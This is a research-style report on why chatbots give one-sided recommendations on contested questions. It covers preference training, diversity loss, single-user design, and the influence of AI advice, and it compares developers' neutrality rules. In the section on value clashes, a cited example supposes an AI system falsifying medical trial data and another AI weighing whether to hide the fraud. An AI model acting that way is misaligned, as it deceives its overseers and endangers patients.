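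| Answer | Usefulness to high-income students (80%) | Usefulness to low-income students (20%) | Average usefulness | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Leaves it out | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant takes most students a little extra time to read and could decide whether the others can afford college. The answer that mentions it is more useful on average, but the reward model ranks it lower because each choice records which answer a student prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from such choices alone, even with unlimited comparisons.

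The two rankings agree when the differences between raters act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. They can differ when a minority has much more at stake, as disabled visitors do in the plaza decision. Giving strong preferences more weight is also risky, because people with the most extreme views would have the most influence.

The Borda count always favors the majority's choice when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters rank approval first, a trial closure second and rejection third, while the other 40 rank the trial first, rejection second and approval third. Approval beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6. The trial loses to approval but beats rejection by 100 to 0, which gives it 0.7. Rejection gets 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks the trial first, although most raters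 would rather approve the plaza outright. The Borda count can thus pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, a known failure listed in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026).

Here pooling produces a compromise, which many people would consider a better answer. But if strong optimization made the model recommend a trial nearly every time, it would still be giving a single recommendation.

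The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also relays Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write countless answers and changes as developers collect ratings. The proof shows that ordinary preference training can let a majority outvote a minority with a great deal at stake, but not how often this happens in today's chatbots.

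### Varied answers or longer ones

The strongest evidence against blaming post-training comes from Lake and colleagues' comparison of the base model with Llama 2 Chat. The chat version's five answers to a question were more alike, but far more of them presented both sides. If the base model's answers were three "yes" and two "no", a user who asked once would see only one side, whereas five "both" answers from the chat version would show every user two.

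Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat version had lost useful information. On 50 open-ended questions, including requests for advice, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of it the chat version's answer covered. Base-model answers that added information tended to be unhelpful. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from the chat version repackaging information or leaving out poor material.

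The worked example is compatible with this finding. Suppose the 100 raters instead compare an answer that only argues for approval with one that sets out the case on each side, and 60 prefer the second. The arithmetic is the same, so a model that starts evenly split between the two answers and is trained with β = 0.1 would give the balanced one about 98 percent of the time. Preference training strengthens whatever raters prefer, so if they prefer balance, it can make the model's answers cover more viewpoints while also making them more alike.

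Readers in the Model Slant research gave higher ratings to neutral political answers, but people in the conflict experiments gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. Preference training could therefore produce more balanced answers about immigration than about a quarrel between flatmates.

Repackaging also can't explain why models repeat the same recommendation. The medical answers described earlier mentioned most of the values at stake, yet a typical model recommended the same treatment almost every time. GPT-4 could classify an answer as "both" even if the answer ended by recommending one side.

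The tests have other limits. The models had at most 7 billion weights, and most of the analysis relied on word overlap or GPT-4's judgment. Presenting both sides is also not always better. One of the 434 questions was about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where treating the sides equally would mislead the reader.

### Newer models before and after post-training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested a more recent model, Olmo 3 7B, at every stage of training. Its developers publish its training data and a copy of the model after each stage. For each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, the researchers drew 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows how variety changed at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%. One version of Olmo reasons at length before it answers, and the other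 answers directly.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference pairs (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Direct answer | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost the most variety while learning to imitate examples, before any preference training. Preference training removed another large share only from the direct-answer version, which had more variety left to lose. Reinforcement learning without the two earlier stages left 93 percent of the variety. This result is weak evidence about the effect of human preferences, however, because that training mainly rewarded mathematics, code and following instructions.

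The source of the training examples may matter. The reasoning version imitated about 2.3 million answers from only two other models, while the direct-answer version also learned from a wider mix. But the developers made the direct-answer version by fine-tuning the reasoning version, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

On questions from PRISM, which include many contested ones, the reasoning version lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. This could be because post-training narrows opinion or because of the repackaging that Lake and colleagues describe, and the measure can't distinguish the two. Sixteen answers would score as nearly identical whether they all presented the same five viewpoints or the same one. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared. The reasoning version's answers to these questions still tended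 to contradict one another, which could mean that it took different positions or that it was incoherent.

They respond to Lake and colleagues with tests on six sets of tasks that have checkable answers. If post-training only removed mistakes, correct answers should vary as much after it as before. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss of variety remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10 percent remained on one coding test. They conclude that both accounts are partly right, and that how much each explains depends on the task. Nobody can apply the same calculation to the plaza question, because it has no agreed set of correct answers.

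Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models, then trained them on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that this second stage barely changed the models' values. The two answers in each pair usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style, so the raters' choices contained little information about values.

That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers report results for three training methods on abortion, immigration and climate change after training on UltraFeedback. Neutrality fell in all nine combinations of method and topic, by 5 to 24 percentage points. On climate change, one method raised support by 27 points, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. These consistent falls in neutrality suggest that ordinary preference data can make a model take sides more often, even if the raters weren't choosing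 between positions.

Preference training can give a model a strong lean when the answers being compared take different positions. Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training the smallest Llama model with DPO to prefer the supportive answers raised its support for immigration by 53 points, but training with PPO on the same data changed almost nothing. The result therefore depends on the method as well as on what the raters compared. The private data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could produce a strong lean or almost none.

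Some studies document narrow answers without identifying the stage that produced them. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* (2026) reports that models' open-ended writing clusters in the middle of the range of human responses and misses much of the edge. It reports no comparison of models before and after post-training, so the gap may already have existed in the base models.

### One user and one objective

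Many people may have a stake in the plaza, but only the council member is writing to the chatbot. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to September 2026, uses the term "single-user assumption" for organizing an assistant's information and authority around one primary user. Chat software typically labels all human input as coming from "the user". Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer that user, and preference training commonly combines all the feedback into one score.

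Much of this account comes from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. They contrast it with an assistant that serves several people and chooses an action $a$ to maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i U_i(a)$$

where $U_i$ is the value of the action to person $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets. They add rules about privacy and about whose instructions take priority. In this notation, an assistant that serves only the council member gives them a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. The delivery drivers' interests then count only if the council member cares about them.

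Absent parties are in a worse position than the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, who at least rated answers, although the majority outvoted them. A delivery driver who never uses the chatbot neither describes the problem nor rates the reply. But raters may care about drivers, and a developer's written rules may require the model to consider them, so one combined score can still reflect their interests.

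There is little evidence that the single-user design causes models to omit people. The review by Chen, Lu and colleagues covers 58 studies and identifies 118 cases in which involving other people created a risk. Most involve problems such as leaked private information, confusion between speakers and conflicting instructions. Of the 123 roles other people played in these cases, only 23 belonged to people who weren't using or communicating through the assistant. A few cases are closer to the plaza problem, such as group travel plans that left out some travelers' preferences. The review included only studies that described a risk, so its counts don't measure how common such failures are. The studies had tested a remedy for 32 of the 118 cases.

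Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on workplace requests from several simulated users, each with a stated level of authority. Models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 86 to 62 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 94 to 87 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol. The strongest model overall, GLM-5.3, lost only 3 percentage points.

All these models received every request under a single user label, so the label alone can't explain why some performed so much better than others. The researchers didn't test a version with a separate label for each person, which would have isolated the label's effect. Conflicting instructions are also harder to carry out under any design. The test also had a right answer, because the person with more authority was supposed to prevail, whereas no such ranking exists between the café owners and the wheelchair users.

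The five-part prompt weakens the case further, because it led the same models to name more affected parties even though they still had only one user. The single-user format may make absent people easy to leave out, but it doesn't prevent a model from naming them.

### The chat format and the wording of the request

The usual chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's, can also make answers less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small models the same instructions with and without the template. Answers varied more without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. When the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the instruction alone produced stories about sports, health and politics, while adding the template produced mostly science stories.

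Because the weights stayed the same, the template clearly caused the difference. It probably cues the assistant behavior that these models had learned from conversations in that format. Even plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" reduced variety. However, the tasks were storytelling, common-sense questions and similar requests, not value trade-offs. Yun and colleagues also measured variety across answers, so their results don't show whether the template makes individual answers omit more views.

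When Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning version of Olmo answer immediately, without visible reasoning, its answers were about as alike as before and often less accurate. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and doesn't come from reasoning first.

The wording of a prompt strongly affects what a single answer contains. Lake and colleagues gave the Llama 2 base model written instructions and three sample answers, without further training. Its answers to the controversial questions became more than five times as long and more consistent with one another. When the prompt also included a summary of the chat version's answer, some of the base model's replies matched the chat version's answers nearly as closely as those answers matched one another. The base model could already write such answers, but it needed to be prompted for them.

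A council member who asks "Should we approve the plaza?" invites a yes or no, and a helpful assistant may reasonably give one. But if rewording a prompt fixes an omission, that doesn't prove the original wording caused it. Wording also doesn't fully explain why chatbots recommend a single option. In the medical study, nearly all answers did so even without an instruction to choose, although a doctor's dilemma may invite a recommendation anyway.

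### Experiments that would separate the causes

Each published comparison changes one or two parts of the process, and few measure both what an answer includes and how often the same verdict recurs. A better set of experiments would start with copies of one open model and change a single part of the process for each copy.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would support it |
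|---|---|---|---|
| Text behind the base model | Continue training one copy on one-sided columns and another on debates | Amount of text and all post-training | The copies still differ in viewpoint coverage after post-training |
| Fine-tuning examples | Use sample answers that present one view or several | Questions, length and base model | Coverage follows the examples and survives preference training |
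| Preference training | Have raters reward either firm verdicts or balance, and vary β | Fine-tuned model, questions and length | Verdicts concentrate as β falls, on whatever the raters preferred |
| Single-user design | Collect ratings from askers only, or also from people the decision affects | Questions, chat template and number of ratings | Answers consider more absent parties, and their interests can change the verdict |
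| Wording of the request | Ask what to do, or what to consider | Model, facts and word limit | Coverage rises or the verdict disappears when the wording changes |

Researchers would need to measure the same three things for every copy: viewpoint coverage, the share of affected parties each answer considers, and the split of verdicts over many fresh conversations. A fixed word limit would keep longer answers from looking fairer only because they have more room. With the published Olmo 3 checkpoints, researchers could take these measurements before and after each existing stage without training anything new.

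The worked example also suggests a test that could distinguish the effect of preference training from that of fine-tuning. Suppose a finished chatbot recommends approving the plaza 98 percent of the time, and 60 percent of raters preferred approval. If the fine-tuned model was evenly split, repeating the preference training with β = 1 should lower the figure to about 60 percent. If the fine-tuned model already recommended approval 98 percent of the time, the same change would leave the figure at about 99 percent, and the developer would have to change the fine-tuning examples instead.

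## Whether a single recommendation is a fault

A developer who knew how to bring that 98 percent down would still need a reason to do it, because a chatbot that nearly always recommends the plaza may be giving good advice. The argument that something is wrong has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On some questions, reasonable people disagree because they weigh values differently.
2. Advice changes what the people who receive it think or do.
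3. An answer that leaves out the rival views makes a choice between values for the user without telling them.
4. On such questions, an answer should therefore show the rival views.

The conclusion is about omission. An answer could show the rival views and still end in a verdict.

### Questions that divide reasonable people

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a city council that can afford to upgrade an outdated hospital or restore a polluted river, but not both. The hospital would serve a large population with poor access to healthcare. The river is a critical source of water and a cultural landmark. If the council splits the money, it will do neither job properly. Tang and colleagues say that there is no universal consensus on such a choice, and that many dilemmas of this kind are "philosophically irreducible".

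The argument requires only that informed and decent people would choose the river, which someone who is sure that the hospital is the right choice can still accept. OpenAI makes a similar point in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's written rules for its models. It writes that models often face questions with no single moral answer everyone can agree on, and that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. If so, better models won't end the disagreement.

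Not every clash of values is contested, though. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, taken from *DailyDilemmas*, an AI system discovers that a second system has falsified medical data to speed up a drug trial. Reporting the fraud would serve truthfulness, while hiding it would supposedly protect the sick children who depend on the drug. But hiding it might not protect them, because the false data exaggerated the drug's benefits. Few informed people would defend hiding the fraud, so a model that recommends reporting it every time is not leaving out a serious rival view.

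### Evidence that advice changes people's judgment

In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each.

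A week later they showed each participant one of the six answers, followed by one of two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that is going to kill five people. In the "switch" dilemma, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" dilemma, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger onto the track. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and told the others that it came from a moral advisor.

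In both dilemmas, people found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice for it than after reading advice against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice changed which judgment the majority gave. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made little difference, although it may have weakened the effect slightly in the bridge dilemma (p = 0.054).

Participants didn't recognize this influence. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made on their own still depended on which advice they had read, so they seem to have adopted ChatGPT's position as their own. They were readier to suspect an effect on others, since only 67 percent thought other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

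The size of the effect is uncertain. As planned, Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the people who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice, 767 of the 1,851 they recruited. People who remember advice are probably easier to influence with it. Everyone received advice, so the experiment couldn't measure how far either answer moved people from what they would have thought on their own. No one read an answer that gave both sides.

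Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, followed this up in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, on moral and other questions. But it had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were easier to influence, whether the adviser was an expert or an AI.

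People have little at stake in their opinions about trolley problems, so those opinions may be unusually easy to change. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial about people's own problems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Each participant talked with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a health, career or relationship question, with prompts that varied the emphasis on safety, how actionable the advice was, and whether the model had the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked about hobbies.

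Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. People weren't noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60 percent followed the advice even when automated graders rated it as high-stakes because it was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse.

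The 75.6 percent of people who reported following the chatbot's advice may include some who already planned to do what it suggested, such as see a doctor, so the figure doesn't measure how many people's decisions the chatbot changed. Nobody checked the reports. The hobby group also received advice, as its chatbot made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that some weren't just carrying out existing plans, but the researchers didn't experimentally vary how surprising the advice was. They also found no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby conversations, so people's willingness to follow the advice isn't evidence that it was good.

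In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to give actionable advice instead of general advice made no reliable difference to how many people followed it. A chatbot that avoided firm verdicts might therefore influence people just as much. This remains uncertain, because general advice can be as one-sided as specific advice, and the trial didn't compare answers that gave one viewpoint with answers that gave several.

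A chatbot's recommendation may influence people partly because they argue less with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to a person disagreed and defended their own positions more. Those who thought they were talking to an AI mostly listened, and it persuaded them more. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, and that they see little point in arguing with an AI because they assume it won't change its mind. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more, and the persuasive advantage of presenting as an AI shrank.

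The AI also lost its advantage when participants read a message they couldn't answer. That fits the trolley experiment, in which people read a transcript and ChatGPT was no more persuasive than a human adviser. A council member who gets only the case for the plaza from a chatbot in a live chat may be less likely to think of the case against it than if a colleague had made the same points.

Exposure to an opposing view can also make people less extreme. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which 1,035 US adults talked with a chatbot designed to challenge their strongest political positions, on subjects such as gun regulation and energy policy. One version was blunt, another acknowledged the participant's view and hedged its own, and a third also asked questions and paraphrased the replies. After talking to the third version, people held less extreme views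 and felt less hostile towards those who disagreed with them. This chatbot always took the other side, so it steered people, much like the approving chatbots in the earlier conflict experiments.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that chatbot advice influences people, but they don't show how much less influence an answer would have if it included the rival views.

### The choice inside a verdict

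Suppose a council member rates the plaza's gain in public space at 4 points and its loss of access at 6, on a single scale. If $w$ is the weight they give public space and $1 - w$ the weight they give access, the plaza is worth building when

$$4w - 6(1 - w) > 0$$

which is true when $w$ is above 0.6. A council member who sets $w$ at 0.7 should vote for the plaza, and one who sets it at 0.5 should vote against it, even if they agree about every fact. A chatbot that simply recommends approval has chosen for both of them. Philosophers who deny that such values share a scale would reject the arithmetic, but on their view the chatbot has even less right to present its verdict as the result of a calculation.

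OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for model behavior, forbids models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and its examples of steering include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". A chatbot can have the same effect without an agenda. If it recommends the plaza because raters slightly preferred the style of such answers, the council member is still missing the same information.

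The hidden choice may not reflect a stable set of priorities. Tang and colleagues represent a model's priorities as a network of arrows, each pointing from the value the model favors in a given context to the one it ranks lower. These arrows can form a circle. For example, a model might recommend the hospital over the river, the river over the plaza, and the plaza over the hospital. If three council members each asked about a different pair, each would get a firm recommendation, but the council couldn't follow all three.

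A chatbot that leaves out a consideration hides nothing from a user who already knows about it. A council member who has sat through three public hearings doesn't need a chatbot to point out that drivers object. The same is true if the user says how to weigh the competing values, for example by explaining that the council has already decided to put access first and wants to know which design fits. But a chatbot often can't tell how much the user knows.

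The conclusion also depends on an unstated principle, that an adviser shouldn't silently decide between other people's values. Most people accept this for a surgeon, who has to explain the alternatives before operating. But an adviser could also follow the principle by declining to advise. Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should decline to answer when a question requires a moral stance, or ideally give arguments on both sides with a caveat. They acknowledge that this may fail because everyday dilemmas are subtle. A chatbot that doesn't recognize one will answer as usual, and an inexperienced user won't notice.

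### Asking for a verdict

A person who asks "Should we approve it?" wants to know what to do. People can freely choose to rely on someone else's judgment, as they do when they ask a friend which phone to buy. The council member may have an hour before the vote, and can always ask for the other side. A chatbot that responds with a survey of opinion treats users as if they couldn't handle a straight answer. It also fails those who came to it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

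This is a good reason for chatbots to give recommendations, but not to leave out rival views. The council member can delegate the choice between public space and access only if they know there is a choice to make. They would ask for the other side only if they suspected it had merit, and Tomaino's participants seldom challenged an AI.

The wheelchair user, however, has not delegated the decision. Someone choosing between painting and sailing for a free month can reasonably settle for one-sided advice, because they will bear most of the consequences. A council member can't accept it on behalf of the people who would lose their parking. The argument that the user asked for a single recommendation is therefore much more convincing for private choices than for public ones.

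### False balance and buried advice

A chatbot that has to include rival views may include bad ones. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a model that tries to be neutral may draw on poorer material, including misinformation. If one merchant claims that pedestrian streets always bankrupt their shops, an answer that presents this claim alongside the results of a trial closure misleads the council.

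Thorough answers are also long, and developers have been trying to shorten answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a February 2026 update that made GPT-5.2 Instant better at putting the most important information first when people seek advice. The company reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant in March and overly long responses in GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Readers may skip a paragraph of objections as they do other caveats. A council member who stops reading before the recommendation is worse off than one who got a short, one-sided answer that happened to be right.

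False balance is mainly a problem with facts. The chatbot can reject the merchant's prediction based on the evidence and still report that merchants don't want to bear the risk of a change that mostly benefits other people. That is a complaint about fairness, which the evidence can't refute. Including a rival view often adds only one sentence to an answer, such as "Someone who puts access first would vote against this, because disabled visitors would have a harder trip."

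OpenAI's rule is that its models should make the best case for every position but give more room to those that are more widely accepted or better supported by evidence. This works well for a question such as whether the Earth is flat, but less well for the plaza, because no evidence can show that public space matters more than access. The room each position gets would then depend only on how widely it is accepted, and disabled visitors who need to park nearby may be a small share of the town. A model that followed the rule strictly might give them half a sentence, although they have the most to lose. For decisions that affect other people, the rule should also account for how much each group stands to lose.

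### Who decides which views are reasonable

When an answer can't include everything, the company that trained the model usually chooses what goes in. A balanced-looking list of three views may mislead a careful reader more than an openly one-sided answer, because the one-sided answer looks like an opinion, while the list gives no sign that the company left out a fourth view.

OpenAI has said publicly how its models should answer some of these questions. They should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance when a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, but state clearly that slavery is wrong when a user asks whether it should be legal. Hardly anyone would object to either instruction, but many questions fall between the two, and on those OpenAI's judgment shapes what a billion users see.

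A chatbot that gives only a verdict doesn't avoid this problem, because the same company's training produced the one view it gives. Outsiders can at least criticize a published rule. Developers can also let the people who hold the views judge the result. The University of Notre Dame describes researcher Jonathan Stray's concept of "maximum equal approval", under which an answer's success depends on whether people on opposing sides agree that it represented them fairly, even if they still disagree with each other. Somebody still has to decide which sides to ask, since drivers and pedestrians might both approve of an answer that left out wheelchair users.

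### If no answer can be neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible in principle as well as in practice. Neutrality favors certain values, such as tolerance and civility, and a moderate position between left and right is still a position. Nobody can confirm that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and others can't fully know its author's intentions. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply. If every answer favors a side, a developer might conclude that an honest recommendation is better than a list of options falsely presented as neutral.

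Their response draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. An answer that leaves out one of six views is closer to neutral than one that leaves out five. The case for showing rival views also doesn't require neutrality. A chatbot can favor the plaza as long as the council member can see that it has put one value ahead of another.

Fisher and colleagues also describe neutrality across a whole market, in which different models lean in different directions. People tolerate opinionated newspapers because other newspapers offer different opinions. A single-perspective chatbot would do less harm if other chatbots gave different advice and users compared them. But the studies described earlier found that models from different companies leaned the same way on public policy and business strategy.

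### A recommendation that names its value

The objections show that a chatbot shouldn't have to list every view or avoid recommending anything. A middle position is to give a recommendation, name the value it rests on, and point out who would object and why. An invented example for the plaza:

> I'd approve the plaza, because I'm giving more weight to public space than to car access. Disabled visitors who need to park near the pharmacy would have good reason to object, and so would the furniture shop. If a harder trip for them matters more to you than a more pleasant downtown, voting no makes sense.

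This answer is slightly shorter than the one-sided one at the start of the report. It is incomplete because it doesn't mention delivery drivers or ambulances, but the council member can see what the recommendation depends on and how to reverse it.

Fisher and colleagues propose something similar, which they call output transparency: labeling an answer's lean instead of promising that it has none. They compare it with three other ways for a single answer to approach neutrality. The table gives their judgments, not measurements.

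| Approach | Useful | Avoids harm | Clear | Fair to all views | Leaves the user in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give related information without answering | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Present all reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answer and label the lean | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these ratings have exceptions. For example, a refusal can do harm if it keeps members of a minority from learning their rights. Still, the table shows why a combination is attractive. A full survey is fair but hard to use. A labeled answer is clear, and although it is unfair to the views it leaves out, adding the strongest objection should recover some of the fairness with little loss of clarity.

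Whether it would also make people less dependent on the verdict is unknown. In the trolley experiment, people who knew that their adviser was a chatbot followed its advice about as readily as those who didn't. But they were told only the source of the advice, whereas the plaza answer above gives readers a reason to reach a different judgment. It also presents the verdict as something the reader might overturn, which could encourage readers to argue, as Tomaino's participants did once they believed the AI was open to persuasion.

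The value a chatbot states might also not be what produced its recommendation. Fisher and colleagues warn that asking a model to analyze its own bias could amplify the bias. A tester could check the stated value by telling the chatbot that the council puts access first. If the chatbot still recommends approval on the same facts, public space was probably not the real reason.

The trolley experiment could be adapted to test the effect on readers. One group would read only a verdict, a second would also read which value the verdict rests on and who would likely object, a third would read the arguments without a verdict, and a fourth would get no advice. In each of the first two groups, half the people would read a verdict for the plaza and half a verdict against it. If naming the value works as intended, the two halves' opinions of the plaza should differ less in the second group than in the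 first.

### What the developers' rules say about a political question

The *Model Spec* quoted here is the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI has updated it at least twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of those updates don't mention the rules on objectivity. The company describes the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. In the Washington Post's mid-2026 test, GPT-5.5 often gave only one side's arguments, which suggests that the gap is larger on political questions.

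One of OpenAI's examples is the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The approved answer gives arguments for and against and recommends nothing, but it doesn't treat the two sides equally. Supporters get two practical arguments, about revenue and quality of life, and a moral one, that the wealthy can afford to contribute more. Opponents get only practical arguments, about investment, innovation and people moving their money abroad. The answer leaves out the view that people have a right to keep what they earn, whatever the effect on growth. A reader could conclude that one side cares about fairness and the other only about the economy.

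Objectivity is a default that users and developers can override. OpenAI requires the override to be explicit so that a change of viewpoint is easy to see. It is easy to see when the user gives the instruction, but a business that builds its own product on an OpenAI model may also give one, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person using the product may not know. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks about its view gets a flat "No" with reasons. A merchants' association could use the same freedom to offer residents a chatbot that argues against the plaza. OpenAI has stricter rules for ChatGPT itself and promises never to use hidden instructions there to compromise objectivity on purpose. The merchants' chatbot fits the argument against hidden choices better than any other case in this section, because somebody made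 the choice deliberately and the user can't see it.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution reflects a similar worry about influence, but it also condemns deliberately vague answers. On the tax question, Claude would therefore have to avoid pushing a conclusion while still stating specifically what each side believes and what is known about the effects of earlier tax increases.

Withholding the verdict seems right for a national political question. Voters rarely need a chatbot's opinion on taxes, and pushing a billion people slightly in the same direction could matter a great deal. But the council member has to vote on a particular plan and may have nobody else to ask, so a conditional recommendation would suit them better. OpenAI's approved answer to a milder question, whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, is conditional. It suggests adoption for people who want to give a home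 to a dog in need, and a breeder for people with specific requirements.

### What they say about a personal dilemma

OpenAI is more reluctant to give a verdict on personal matters than many users would expect. In its example, a user is no longer sure they like their boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. The approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when the user's feelings began to change. OpenAI rejects an answer that tells the user to leave, because it makes the decision for them.

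The rejected answer is also wrong to infer that the relationship is over merely because the user asked. If the user had described two years of broken promises, there would have been grounds for a recommendation, and "only you can decide" would have been less helpful. OpenAI doesn't want its models to be passive, either. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a balance between not steering users and giving them critical feedback when appropriate. For legal, medical and financial questions, however, it wants its models to provide information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals.

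Anthropic's constitution is more permissive, because it lets Claude express concern about a choice while respecting the user's right to make it. If the woman deciding whether to leave her small town for a city has a father nearby who relies on her help, the two companies' rules would probably produce different answers. A model that followed OpenAI's example would ask what she hopes to find in the city and let her work it out. Claude could add that it is worried about her plan because she hasn't mentioned who would help her father.

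Both answers would rightly leave the decision with her, but only the second would take into account her father, who would be affected by the move but isn't part of the conversation. OpenAI's approved answer about the boyfriend considers only the user's feelings. That is defensible for a breakup, since nobody owes another person a relationship, but the same approach would serve the father badly. If the woman then explained that she had already turned down two such jobs and that her brother could take over the weekly visits, a chatbot could reasonably recommend the move. It should add that the recommendation puts her career ahead of being close to her father, and that he might object even if her brother never missed a visit.

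## Methods for getting several perspectives from a model

A chatbot that warns the woman that her father may object has to guess what his objection would be. It might write that he would be lonely, when he is actually worried about who will drive him to the hospital, or would like her to take the job. Mentioning him improves the advice only if he would make that objection.

Any method that adds perspectives to an answer raises three questions: whether real people hold the added viewpoints, whether those people would state them that way, and whether the user makes a better decision. Researchers have worked mostly on the first. The studies of training, steering, prompting and simulated stakeholders described below cannot show whether users decide better, because nobody in them used the output to make a real decision.

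### Rewarding coverage during training

Training can make a model give several viewpoints without being asked. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes an attempt with four small open models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The data came from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations. For each situation, a language model had written relevant values, rights and duties, which people reviewed. In more than half of the 31,028 situations, at least one viewpoint repeated another. The researchers deleted the repeats. Where only three or four viewpoints remained, they had a model write more, which people checked and edited.

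The models first imitated 16,000 sample answers, each with a list of viewpoints followed by a summary. Then came reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favors those with the highest rewards. To calculate the reward, software compares the viewpoints in an answer with ValuePrism's reference viewpoints for that situation. It pairs two only if each is the other's closest match, and it uses each reference once, so making the same point twice earns no extra coverage. The two main parts of the reward are

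$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference viewpoints matched}}{\text{all reference viewpoints}} \qquad r_{\text{uniq}} = \frac{\text{distinct viewpoints in the answer}}{\text{all viewpoints in the answer}}$$

Coverage earns up to 1.5 points and uniqueness up to 0.3, both in steps. Correct formatting adds up to 0.2.

Suppose there are five reference viewpoints on the plaza and an answer lists four viewpoints. Three match reference viewpoints, and the fourth repeats one of those three. The answer earns 1.2 points for coverage of 3/5 and 0.1 for uniqueness of 3/4. If the model replaced the repeat with a distinct viewpoint that nobody holds, the answer would earn the full 0.3 for uniqueness, because the reward counts distinct viewpoints whether or not the unmatched ones are real.

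The table compares two of the trained models with models that only received a prompt. The first column of scores shows another model's average rating of how strongly the answers support ValuePrism's viewpoints. The second shows coverage on OvertonBench.

| Model | ValuePrism viewpoints (0–100) | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
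| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

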